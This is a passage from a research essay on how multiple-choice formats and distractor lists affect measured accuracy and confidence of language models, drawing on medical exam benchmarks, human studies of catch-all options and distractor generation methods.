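It is less clear that the models are making a mistake. Guo and colleagues treat the three options as equivalent because each avoids a wrong answer. But a model that is confident the right answer is missing should choose "none of the above", not "I don't know". In the Australian question, this applies to a model that is confident the capital is Sydney. Low use of "I don't know" is evidence of overconfidence only when the model is uncertain, and CLEAR did not record the token probabilities that might have shown whether it was.

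Another experiment added "I don't know" as a fifth option alongside "none of the above" and three distractors. The prompt told the models to choose "none" if they could confidently rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they were too uncertain to decide.

| Question set | Chose "I don't know" (%) | Chose a distractor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 8 | 63 |
| MedQA | 9 | 52 |
| JAMA | 5 | 71 |

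GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on every set, and GPT-4o in fewer than 3%. On the JAMA cases, only four of the 17 models changed as Guo and colleagues expected, shifting some of their choices to "I don't know" from the distractors, from "none", or from both.

They warn that offering "I don't know" can increase wrong choices, and for some models it did. When GPT-5.2 answered immediately, its rate of wrong choices rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. When it reasoned first, the rate fell by 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose by 7 on MedQA. Averaged over all models, the rate probably fell. Without the option, models answering immediately chose a distractor in 68%, 62% and 74% of cases on the three sets. If the averages in the table also come from immediate-answer runs, adding the option reduced wrong choices by 3 to 10 points.

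Noticing that the right answer is missing may also be a different ability from knowing how reliable one's own answers are. MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, tests both. 2025 work based on it argued that language models lack the metacognition (knowledge of their own knowledge) needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses the set with GPT-5.5 and the small model gpt-4.1-nano. It argues that metacognition consists of several abilities, and measures confidence separately from how well a model recognises missing answers and questions with no known answer. On this view, a model with a low ECE on ordinary exam questions could still fail to notice that the right drug is not on the list.

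The added option can also be that the question gives too little information. Afrasyab removed the patient's history from each MedQA question, leaving only the final question and the answers, and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The four models still chose a diagnosis or treatment in 10% to 20% of cases. On MedMCQA the rate was 86% to 92%, which Afrasyab attributes to the test's short questions, since the text that remains is often enough to answer them.

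### "All other problems" in human judgement

People also give too little probability to a catch-all. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams that sort the reasons a car might fail to start into branches, such as battery, fuel and ignition problems. A fault tree usually ends with a branch for everything else.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.30 to the battery, 0.25 to fuel, 0.25 to ignition and 0.20 to all other problems. If the fuel and ignition branches are missing from the diagram, "all other problems" now includes them and should get 0.70. In the experiments, people were largely insensitive to such omissions. *Fault Trees* also reports that people judged a branch more important when it was split into two, although the causes were the same.

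Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low probability people give to the last branch, "all other". Roughly, people may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure what "all other" covers (ambiguity), or may trust the diagram to include everything important (credibility). That trust would be reasonable in an exam, where the correct answer is normally on the list.

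*Support Theory* (1994) gives a more general account. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which reflects the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

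This has the same form as closed-list confidence, with support in place of probability. People tend to give a broad description such as "some other drug" less support than they give its parts in total when the parts are named separately. Suppose a pharmacist comparing treatments for paracetamol poisoning gives acetylcysteine a support of 6, methionine 3 and activated charcoal 1. With all three named, the judged probability of acetylcysteine is 6/10, or 0.60. If "some other drug" replaces the two alternatives and the pharmacist gives it a support of only 2, the probability rises to 6/8, or 0.75, without any new evidence. In later experiments, physicians showed the same tendency, discounting unspecified possibilities when they judged the diagnosis or prognosis of individual patients.

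The language models' results may have a different cause despite the resemblance, but the theory makes a prediction that would be easy to test on models. They should give more probability to a catch-all that reads "another drug, such as methionine or activated charcoal" than to "none of the above". Naming examples would be a less general remedy, however, because someone would first have to think of the missing answers.

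### Is it only an unfamiliar exam convention?

A low score on these questions may be a poor measure of medical knowledge. A model that has learned from exams in which the correct answer is always listed could reasonably pick the best available option and fail because it misunderstood the task. Afrasyab's results give this objection some support, since models that had been told about the extra option usually chose it.

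But explaining the convention is often not enough. The prompts in CLEAR also included instructions on when to choose "none". Elhady and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, and in most cases the answer to at least one was "None of the above", but accuracy still fell by 12 points. In the bladder study, solved examples raised o3's rate of correctly choosing "none" from 45.5% to about 64%, but barely changed the rate or lowered it in the other three models. MedGemma 27B's rate fell from 13.6% to zero.

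People also have trouble with "none of the above," even when they are familiar with it. Elhady and colleagues cite research in which the option lowered students' confidence and led them to avoid it even when it was correct.

Reasoning before answering seems to help more than examples do. In CLEAR, it increased how often models chose "none", on average, by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases, while accuracy when the correct answer was listed changed by 2 points or less. The two reasoning models in the test by Bedi and colleagues had the smallest losses. When Elhady and colleagues let models reason about questions from MMLU and related sets, two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points. Reasoning would be less likely to help if the models simply didn't know the rule than if they had trouble checking and rejecting each answer. But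 Llama 3.1 8B chose "none" 25 points less often on MedQA when it reasoned first.

Guo and colleagues instead suspect training on human feedback, which can make models too eager to give the user an answer. The results from Elhady and colleagues do not fit this explanation well. Across the eight models they tested, the average loss was 12.6 points before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and 13.0 points after. Such training may still explain why models avoid "I don't know" and "I need assistance", which Elhady and colleagues did not test.

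The objection about exam conventions does not apply to a conversation. Afrasyab took 50 medical conversations from HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. The models did not have to choose from a list and could ask for the missing details or point out that something was missing. Two independent clinicians reviewed 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One judged that 52% dealt appropriately with the missing information, the other 70%. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, so Afrasyab, a physician, picked out 28 replies to messages that had lost important clinical facts. The clinicians' figures for these replies were 46% and 68%.

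## Which questions have wrong answers that can be listed in advance

By the rough estimate above, about 87% of the wrong answers that models gave to medical questions were not among the options. A better list might include more of them, but whether one is possible depends on the question. The set of possible answers may be infinite, or finite but too large to score. For a set of any size, a short list may or may not include most of the wrong answers that models give.

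A question can meet some of these conditions and not others. "Who was Rembrandt's wife?" has a finite set of possible answers, because only so many people have ever lived, but no evaluator can score billions of names. A short list might still work, because a model that gets the question wrong may well name Geertje Dircx or Hendrickje Stoffels, who each lived with Rembrandt after his marriage to Saskia van Uylenburgh. But a model asked about the wife of an obscure surveyor might invent a different plausible name each time, and a short list could miss most of them.

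The question "What is 47 × 6?" has infinitely many possible answers, but mistakes often have a recognisable cause. Forgetting to carry gives 242 instead of 282, adding instead of multiplying gives 53, and taking 7 × 6 to be 48 gives 288. If a model makes mainly these mistakes, using these three answers as distractors covers most of the probability it assigns to wrong answers.

When the set of possible answers is finite and small enough to score, the evaluator can list them all. Distractor coverage is then 1, and closed-list confidence equals the open probability. Otherwise, coverage depends on whether the model's errors cluster on a few wrong answers.

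Exams often leave out possible answers even when a complete list would be short. One Polish exam question gives three statements about the complications of chemotherapy and asks which are true. There are 2³ = 8 possible answers, counting "none", but the exam offers only five: 1 and 2, all three, 1 and 3, only 2, and only 3. A candidate who believes that only statement 1 is true has to pick a different answer.

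*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka et al., 2026) removed the combinations from such questions and had models name the true statements themselves. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell from 84.0% to 62.8% accuracy on the final exam for medical graduates. By the correction used earlier, random guessing among five options can explain at most 4 of those 21 points.

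### What a list could hold

| Question | What a list could hold | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or maybe | Every answer | Conditions, such as "only in children" |
| Coded diagnosis | Every code in the classification | Codes that don't exist, two diagnoses at once |
| Drug name | Every licensed drug | Combinations, drug classes, treatments that are not drugs |
| Dose or laboratory value | Outdated and foreign values, tenfold slips, wrong units | Any other number |
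| Next step in management | A fixed menu of tests or treatments | Sequences of steps, waiting, referral |
| Named person, place or work | Relatives, rivals, namesakes | Obscure or invented names |
| Mathematics | Results of known slips | Mistakes nobody foresaw |
| Code | Common bugs | Most other faulty programs |
| Long answer | Well-known false claims | New false claims, omissions |

PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, allows only yes, no or maybe, so scoring those three covers every valid answer. This format loses detail, because an evaluator would have to file a model's free-form answer such as "yes, but only in patients under 65" under yes or maybe.

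Coded diagnoses can be listed in full, but the list is long: the US version of the International Classification of Diseases has roughly 70,000 codes. An evaluator doesn't have to score each one separately, because many begin with the same characters. If a model gives almost no probability to codes starting with J, the letter for respiratory diseases, the evaluator can rule out hundreds of codes with one calculation. The classification is complete partly because it includes catch-all codes, such as those for "other specified" diseases. When a model picks one of those, the evaluator still doesn't know which disease it would name in words.

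Drug names are easier to list, since licensed drugs number in the low thousands. They are common answers in MedMCQA, so a complete list would help with a sizeable share of its questions. Even a textbook's list of antidotes would include methionine, which was missing from the options for the paracetamol question.

For doses and laboratory values, the evaluator can list ranges instead of single numbers. A potassium level is below, within or above the normal range, so these three options cover every possible value. But unless the ranges are narrow, a dose ten times too high counts the same as one slightly too high.

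Some mathematics contests limit answers to a finite set. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a whole number from 0 to 999, so an evaluator could score all thousand. However, a model that reasons before answering may arrive at a number that had almost no probability before the reasoning. The evaluator would have to average the scores over many chains of reasoning, and counting the final answers would be simpler. Mistakes in a long problem can also start at many different steps, so the wrong answers may cluster less than they do for 47 × 6.

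Programs are usually easier to check than to list. Ten tests sort all possible programs into at most 1,024 patterns of passes and failures, and the evaluator needs no examples of faulty code. For a long answer, the nearest equivalent is to split it into claims and ask whether each one is true. The evaluator can't write these yes-or-no questions until the model has answered, and they miss anything the model left out.

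### Wrong answers about Australian clinical rules

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which drugs the government subsidises, what a doctor may bill and when a patient is due for a vaccine. The models fill in named fields, and a program compares these with an answer key. There are 228 fields:

| Kind of answer | Fields | Share |
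|---|---|---|
| Number | 103 | 45% |
| Yes or no | 85 | 37% |
| Free text | 26 | 11% |
| Choice from listed options | 14 | 6% |

An evaluator can list every wrong answer for the yes-or-no fields and the fields with options, which together make up 43% of the total. But a question can have several fields, and the model earns the point only if all of them are right. One question asks whether a clinic may quote patients' praise on its website, and what the maximum fine is. An evaluator can list the one wrong answer to the first part, but not every wrong amount for the fine. The law forbids such advertising, with a fine of up to $60,000 for an individual. Only 12 of the 28 models got both parts right without seeing the rule.

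Epstein changed eleven questions from free text to multiple choice after the first round of testing, because the program had been rejecting correct answers that were worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". The options combined the models' earlier answers with real alternatives from the same rule.

For nine of these questions, Epstein counted the cases in which a model was wrong both from memory and with the rule in front of it. The count fell from 107 to 16 after the change. Ignoring capital letters, punctuation and similar details would have eliminated only 25 of the 107 cases, and in most of the others the model had paraphrased the answer key. On one of the eleven questions, accuracy from memory rose from 0% to 96%. The models may have known the answer and worded it differently, or the list may have made it easier to find. Epstein's data can't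 distinguish between these explanations.

Wrong answers are easier to list in advance for rules, such as medical guidelines, than for most numbers, because outdated and foreign versions of the rules are on record. All 28 models wrongly answered a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule, so listing that one wrong answer would have covered 89% of the errors. On a question about the antibiotic dose for a child's ear infection, eight models gave the dose from another country's guidance.

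It is less clear how many wrong answers can be listed in advance. In July 2026, ten models gave 571 wrong answers from memory, and Epstein could trace the origin of 153. Of these, 66% were outdated Australian rules, 22% were foreign rules and 12% matched no known rule. A list of outdated and foreign rules would therefore have covered about 135 of the 571 answers (24%) if none of the untraced answers came from such rules, and 97% if all of them did. The traced answers are probably not typical, since an answer copied from an old rule is easier to trace than an invented one.

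A change in the rules can also make a wrong answer correct or a correct answer wrong. The original key for a question about rheumatic fever came from a 2017 review, but the guideline changed in 2020. Nineteen models gave the current duration of treatment, and the program marked them wrong. Anyone who builds a list from old rules has to check that the answer in the key is still correct.

### How exam writers choose distractors

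An exam needs only a few tempting wrong answers to separate candidates who know the subject from those who don't. In *Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) say that a distractor in a reading-comprehension test should be wrong but plausible, and should differ from the other distractors, because a candidate can reject two similar options for the same reason. They also point out that the number of valid distractors for such a question is vast, and that the ones people have written are unlikely to include all the good ones.

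Style rules may further narrow the choice of wrong answers. A guide from the American College of Surgeons, based on a manual from the National Board of Medical Examiners, warns against clues that help candidates who are merely good at tests, such as a distractor that doesn't fit the grammar of the question, a correct answer that is longer or more specific than the others, or a list in which only three of the five options are plausible. A common mistake may therefore be unsuitable as a distractor. For example, pumping the patient's stomach would stand out if the other options were all drugs, no matter how many people would suggest it.

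Exam writers also try out their questions on real candidates, which lets them replace distractors that nobody chooses. The remaining distractors should match the mistakes students make, and some evidence suggests that they do. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*, took 100 questions from the US medical licensing exam and made a second version of each by removing the options. They put both versions into an internal medicine exam that usually counted towards students' grades. Each student answered two questions with options and two without, and never saw the same question both ways.

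Four fairly difficult questions became very difficult when their answer options were removed. For three of these, Mee and colleagues found that many of the wrong answers were variations on the original distractors, which the students had not seen. This evidence comes from only three questions, and Mee and colleagues do not give the exact share of such answers.

Even carefully written lists contain wrong options that hardly anyone chooses. In the same study, 1% of students on average chose the least popular wrong option. Since students chose a wrong option about 20% of the time, the least popular one accounted for roughly one wrong choice in twenty, and a list without it would cover almost as many of the students' mistakes.

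That 1% also suggests that students rarely guess at random. Random guessers would choose every option equally often, so the share of students who guess any given option at random is probably no larger than the share who choose the least popular distractor. Mee and colleagues conclude that random guessing explains less than a tenth of the difference between the two formats. If language models also rely on partial knowledge, the correction for guessing applied to them earlier may attribute too much to chance.

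How popular a wrong answer is depends on who takes the test. Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, analysed two large sets of answers to a physics test with five to nine options per question. Students in one set were more likely than those in the other to choose the most common wrong answer, and less likely to choose rarer ones. On one question, two wrong options each attracted fewer than 1% of the first group. Smith and colleagues also ranked the wrong answers by how much physics the students who chose them seemed to understand, and for most questions the rankings differed between the two sets.

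Language models probably differ from medical students more than two groups of physics students differ from each other. Their training data can include outdated textbooks and guidelines from many countries, which may be why eight models gave a foreign dose in the Australian test. A model might choose an option that no student chooses, and its most common mistake might be one that the exam writer never thought of.

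### Exam questions that can stand without their options

Before grading any answers, Mee and colleagues asked three physicians whether each question was still fair without its options. The physicians rejected 29 of the 100. For example, the options for "Which of the following is the best next step in diagnosis?" might be five laboratory tests, from which the student can see what kind of step to name. Without those options, there can be too many defensible answers for any grading guide to cover. A longer list of distractors helps little with such questions, because many of the unlisted answers are not wrong.

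One question about the next step in diagnosis passed the review but became very difficult without its options. The correct answer was "No further testing is indicated". Mee and colleagues explain that students may have assumed they had to name a test, whereas seeing the option would have prompted them to consider ordering none.

Lasik and colleagues sorted a much larger collection with a program that looks for certain patterns of wording. It contained 38,431 questions with five options each, from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, including English versions of two exams. They found that 26,077 questions, or 68%, were suitable for at least one of four changes:

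- the model names the true statements itself, as in the chemotherapy question;
- the exam loses options such as "answers A and B are correct", and the model marks every correct answer;
- "None of the answers is correct" replaces the correct option;
- the question loses all its options and becomes open-ended.

The last change, making a question open-ended, had the strictest criterion because the question had to be answerable from its text alone. The published percentages imply that 1,772 questions met it, less than 5% of the collection. Questions that also suited the "none" version became open-ended, so overlap between the two groups did not lower the count.

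Part of the difference from the 71% that passed in the American study comes from the method. Three physicians read the American questions along with students' answers to them, while a program that searches for patterns will miss many suitable questions. Mee and colleagues had also considered only questions with a single best answer in areas such as diagnosis and drug treatment. The share of a question bank that can be used without answer options therefore depends on how the questions were selected and who checks them.

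Even the strict Polish filter let through some poor questions. Six medical experts reviewed 1,200 answers to open-ended questions, and rejected 167 because the question was invalid, for example because it was unclear or outdated. Others had more than one reasonable interpretation. Lasik and colleagues examined 71 answers on which an expert had disagreed with all of seven AI judges. In 20 of them, the model had answered a valid interpretation of the question that differed from the one implied by the original options. The experts accepted 19 of these answers, while the AI judges usually rejected such answers because they did not match the key. (One expert's ratings were so different from the others' that Lasik and colleagues also reported the results without them, which left 7 such answers out of 43.)

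Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models on the open-ended questions and graded the answers with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qwen3.5-122B did best, averaging 63.1% over the seven sets of exams. It scored 68.0% on the exam for medical graduates and 52.8% on the one for specialists. Its 76.2% on the pharmacists' exam is based on only 21 questions, and counting every question equally would lower its overall average to about 59%. The best medical model, Meditron3-70B, averaged 46.5%.

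When given answer options, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 75.1% across all the exam questions, so the 12-point difference does not measure the effect of removing the options. The open-ended scores may also be somewhat too high, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270 of the 743 answers used to check the grading as correct, while the experts accepted 220.

### Longer lists in medical education

Medical schools have long worried that options give the answer away, and some have tried extended-matching questions, which have a much longer list of options. Coderre, Harasym and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, compared standard five-option questions with an extended-matching version that had more than ten. Wilson and Case, in *Extended Matching Questions*, discuss the format as an alternative to both ordinary multiple choice and free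 answers. The research that Mee and colleagues review shows that longer lists make questions harder and take more time. Part of the added difficulty must come from fewer lucky guesses, since a random guess succeeds 20% of the time with five options and 5% with twenty.

The same list of options can also serve every question in an exam. *Formative Assessment of Diagnostic Testing in Family Medicine with Comprehensive MCQ* describes an exam in which 456 sixth-year medical students chose tests for patients in general practice from a long list of basic laboratory and imaging tests, and rated their certainty. Their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions about the same subjects explained only 21.3% of the variation in their scores on this exam, a correlation of about 0.46. Some of the difference may come from the certainty ratings, which affected the exam scores.

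This format lets an exam writer list in advance the possible next steps in managing a patient, at least when the next step is a test. The writer no longer has to guess which wrong tests a student might order, because the list includes the tests a general practitioner would normally consider. The list still leaves out waiting, referring the patient or starting treatment without a test.

The "uncued" format extends the idea to a list of hundreds of answers. *A Solution to the Cueing Effects of Multiple-Choice Questions* (Veloski et al., 1993) studied it as a way to estimate how much ordinary options help medical students. Searching such a long list for something that looks right is hard, so students have more reason to think of an answer first, but they can still recognise the correct answer when they find it. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* makes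 this objection to both uncued and extended-matching questions, which may still encourage students to study for recognition.

With the cloze form of this test, an evaluator can score several hundred answers without showing the language model any of them, which is not possible with people. Synonyms would still cause difficulties, as would models that reason before they answer.

In very-short-answer questions, students write one to four words instead of choosing from a list, and a computer can mark most of the answers. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, tried the format with 266 medical students, arguing that doctors have no list of choices in real life. In a later study by Sam's group, students answered the same questions with and without options, in different orders. Scores were higher with options, but the difference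 was much smaller when the options came first, presumably because students remembered them when answering the second version.

Mee and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by never giving a student the same question twice. On the 71 questions that remained fair without options, students got 80% right with the options and 65% without. This 15-point drop is close to the smallest drops for language models in the diagnostic study, which used different questions. Students also took longer without options, 105 seconds per question compared with 83. Thirteen of the questions were easier without options. Mee and colleagues found no clear evidence that a single very tempting distractor was responsible, which was the explanation earlier researchers had given for such cases.

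Pooled results are less certain. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, combined three studies with 1,191 participants. Students scored 0.52 standard deviations lower on very short answers, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 1.34 lower to 0.30 higher. It grew to 0.86 standard deviations and became significant when Sher and colleagues excluded one study, in which students had scored higher without options. Investigators had marked that study's short answers by hand, which could have affected the scores, but the conclusion still depends on excluding it. The randomised experiment is therefore better evidence that options raise students' scores.

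### Where listing works, and for which model

A complete list of wrong answers is practical for yes-or-no questions, coded diagnoses, and single drugs and tests from a fixed menu, if the model has to answer in those terms. For numbers set by rules, an evaluator should list outdated and foreign values but still has to check how many errors they cover. Names and mathematical answers need the same check for each question. A list does not suit open questions about what to do next, programs or long answers, because too many different replies can be right or wrong.

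A short list of wrong answers that works for one model may not work for another. Suppose two models each give Canberra a probability of 0.5 as the capital of Australia. The first puts most of the rest on Sydney, and the second puts most of it on Melbourne. An evaluator who has tested only the first model lists Sydney and two small towns, which cover 90% of that model's wrong-answer probability but only 10% of the second's. By the coverage formula, closed-list confidence in Canberra is 0.53 for the first model and 0.91 for the second. The second model appears far more reliable only because the list omits Melbourne, its most likely wrong answer.

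The Australian test offered a small check for this problem. Some of its distractors were wrong answers from models that Epstein had tested in July and September. Three models tested in October, all made by Anthropic, had contributed none. If the lists suited only the models they came from, the October models should have found those questions relatively easy. Instead, they scored 5.5 points lower on them than on the other questions, compared with 3.7 points lower for the older models. The comparison uses only 33 answers from the October models, and Epstein notes that it could not detect a modest effect. A stronger test would collect each model's wrong free-response answers and count how many appear on a list made from another model's answers.

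## Generating the list of wrong answers with a language model

A list built from one model's mistakes can miss another's, as the example of Sydney and Melbourne showed. An evaluator can instead build a new list for each model and question by collecting wrong answers from the model under test. If the model tends to answer "Sydney", asking it the question a few times without listed options will put Sydney on the list. But each model is then tested with its own distractors, so two models' scores no longer come from the same test.

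### Five ways to find wrong answers

The simplest way to generate the list is to ask the model the question many times, with some randomness, and keep every different answer. Beam search finds different answers more directly. At each step, it extends a fixed number of partial answers (ten, say) by one token and keeps the ten most probable results. An evaluator can also ask a model for several possible answers in one reply, train a second model to write wrong answers, or use the correct answers to other questions.

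| Method | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One reply per draw, many of them repeats | Answers the model rarely gives |
| Beam search | One search, with access to token probabilities | Answers whose probability is split among many wordings |
| Prompting for a list | One reply | Answers that turn up in free replies but not in lists |
| Trained generator | Training, then one reply per question | Mistakes that exam writers did not foresee |
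| Borrowed answers | Almost nothing | Mistakes that are not the answer to another question |

Wrong answers borrowed from other questions can miss even the most obvious mistake. In a set of questions about national capitals, Sydney would never be a borrowed answer to the question about Australia, because it is not a national capital. Borrowing makes more sense where no record of real mistakes exists. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write documents, questions and answers about them, then turned the questions into multiple choice. Because the events are invented, there are no earlier mistakes to collect, so the answers to other questions are a natural source of distractors.

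Prompting for a list works with any model, but the answers may be poor. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that answers written all at once were worse than answers sampled one at a time. A list can also follow a pattern that separately sampled answers would not. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 listed the numbers from 1 to 10 as answers to how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia.

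Wang and Stengel-Eskin also used an approximation of beam search for closed models that reveal only their most probable tokens. The program takes the model's main answer, finds places where a different token was also likely, substitutes that token, and has the model complete the answer from there. For the Mufti question, this produced some smaller numbers as well as 17, 20, 12, 22 and 11 years, all of which the list from the single prompt had missed.

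### A thousand answers to each question

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on how much a list gains from more sampling. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked who a person had married, who wrote a book, who made a product, or which record label represented a musician.

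They wanted to measure what a model knows, including knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. They define knowledge of a question's answer as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one gets the higher score. This resembles AUROC, but it compares answers to the same question. In principle, the pairs should include every plausible answer in every wording. For a question about a marriage, that would mean scoring about 8.2 billion people as possible answers. A random selection of people would be easier to score, but most would be so obviously wrong that any method would reject them. Sampling from the model finds wrong answers that it is likely to give.

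One of Gekhman and colleagues' questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers by their probability as text, by P(True), and with a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers had trained the probe on other questions to predict whether an answer is correct.

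| Answer | Correct? | Text probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

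If the only options had been Volvo, BMW engines and Stellantis, closed-list confidence in Volvo would have been close to 1, even though BMW is by far the model's most probable answer. Sampling answers from the model puts BMW on the list without anyone having to think of the engine.

Across all the questions, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than any score based on token probabilities. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was the best of the other scores in every combination of model and question type.

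Later samples added little probability to the lists. For Mistral 7B's answers about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found, so the list probably wasn't missing any common answer. But many rare answers could still hold a large share of the probability. If 30,000 missing names each had a probability of 0.00001, they would hold 0.30 in total, yet another 200 samples would find only about 60 of them and add 0.0006. Estimating the probability outside the list requires a separate calculation based on how often samples still produce new answers.

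A model can give many different answers to a question that has only one correct answer. Figures from a check of the grading imply that each model gave an average of more than 200 different answers per question about a marriage, so a complete list would have to be very long.

For 64% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples matched the answer key exactly, and for 56%, none was correct in any wording. An evaluator who needs distractors can add the correct answer from the key, as Gekhman and colleagues did, but a system that has to choose its own answer from the samples can't.

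For 9% of questions, the probe scored the added correct answer above every wrong one, even though no sample had been correct. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the added answer also had a text probability below 0.01. Missing answers therefore limit what a system can gain by choosing among its samples. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the choices, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

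These results suggest that a model can contain information about an answer it almost never gives. But some of the 9% could have another explanation. The probe learned from pairs in which the correct answer was the model's first choice and the wrong one came from sampling with extra randomness, so it may have partly learned to prefer well-formed names, such as those in the answer key. In any case, the hidden information does not help someone who asks the model a question, because the open probability of the correct answer is still close to zero.

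### Comparing generated distractors with human ones

One way to judge a generated list is to compare it with the distractors, or wrong options, that exam writers produced. In *DiVERT*, Fernandez, Scarlatos and colleagues (2024) trained a system with 7-billion-parameter models on 1,434 mathematics questions for children aged 10 to 13. Each question had three distractors, and teachers had described the error behind each one. For a new question, the system first writes a possible error, such as confusing factors with multiples, and then the wrong answer that error leads to. It produces 100 candidates and keeps the most probable.

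| Result | 3 generated | 10 generated |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one human distractor reproduced | 76.3% | 87.3% |
| Average share of human distractors reproduced | 42.9% | 63.2% |
| Questions with all three reproduced | 13.4% | 37.0% |

Even with ten attempts, the system missed more than a third of the distractors that people had written. When prompted to describe an error before each distractor but given no examples, GPT-4o reproduced 35.3% of them with three attempts and 50.0% with ten.

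A generated distractor can be plausible even when it doesn't match one written by a person. For a question asking for the lowest common multiple of 12 and 15, the human distractors are 180, 15 and 3, while the system's first three are 27, 3 and 15. The system misses 180, the product of the two numbers, but a child could easily answer 27, their sum. The match figures measure agreement with exam writers, which would equal distractor coverage only if the exam writers had listed every mistake and each mistake were equally common. People also disagree about which errors are realistic. When two experienced mathematics teachers rated descriptions of errors, partly by how likely a real student was to make them, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.33.

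Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, instead judged generated distractors by whether models rank in the same order on them as on human-written ones. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions to write three distractors when given a question and its correct answer. A filter removed duplicates and any distractor that repeated the correct answer. They then replaced all the distractors in MMLU with generated ones and tested 21 open models, each with no solved examples and with five.

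The rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Accuracy fell by 5 percentage points on average, so the new questions were slightly harder. Some of the added difficulty may have come from flawed questions. When the correct answer was "all of these", the generator sometimes wrote false statements as the other options, which made "all of these" wrong.

A stable ranking does not show that the distractors cover the models' mistakes. Three models that answer 30%, 50% and 70% of questions correctly without options might score 80%, 90% and 95% with a list that leaves out most of their mistakes. Their order would be the same, so the rank correlation would be 1, but the scores would greatly overstate the models' reliability. Byun and Choi's models also ranged from near chance to about 80% on the original questions, and a test can separate models that far apart even with mediocre distractors.

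Their second check doesn't measure coverage either. They measured how evenly models spread their probability over the letters A to D, once with the original distractors and once with the generated ones, and found a close match. Since the four probabilities always add up to 1, an answer outside the list cannot affect the result. Measuring coverage would require the same models to answer the questions without a list of options.

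### Turning a generated list into a confidence figure

In 2023, Ren and colleagues tried turning free-answer questions into multiple choice to get a better confidence score. They sampled four answers to each TruthfulQA question from Google's PaLM 2, removed duplicates, labeled the rest with letters and asked the model which was correct. The score for the chosen letter barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53.

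Ren and colleagues identified three problems with this method. The score can change with the order of the options, so they shuffled the options and averaged the results. If several of the sampled answers are correct, the probability is split among them and confidence is too low. If all of them are wrong, the model still has to choose one, so they added "None of the above" as an option and treated a high probability for it as a sign that the chosen answer was wrong. AUROC rose to 0.73, while accuracy stayed at 58%. The probability of a catch-all option can therefore help rank answers even if it does not equal the total probability of all unlisted answers.

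Asking whether the chosen answer was correct, without showing the others, worked about as well (0.74). Combining this with the "none" score gave the best result, 0.75. Asking separately also keeps the score from depending on which other answers were sampled.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin built a method on such separate questions, called DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), to address a weakness of stated confidence and P(True). A model that knows little about a subject may accept almost any claim about it, a tendency they call suggestibility. For example, it might give a confidence of 0.6 that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980, and also 0.6 that he was born in 1990.

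They assume that suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence by the same factor for every possible answer to a question. If the answers exclude one another and cover every possibility, the underlying confidences add up to 1. The sum of the reported confidences then equals the factor, so dividing each one by the sum removes it. This is the same calculation as closed-list confidence, but it uses separate judgements of the answers instead of their probabilities as text.

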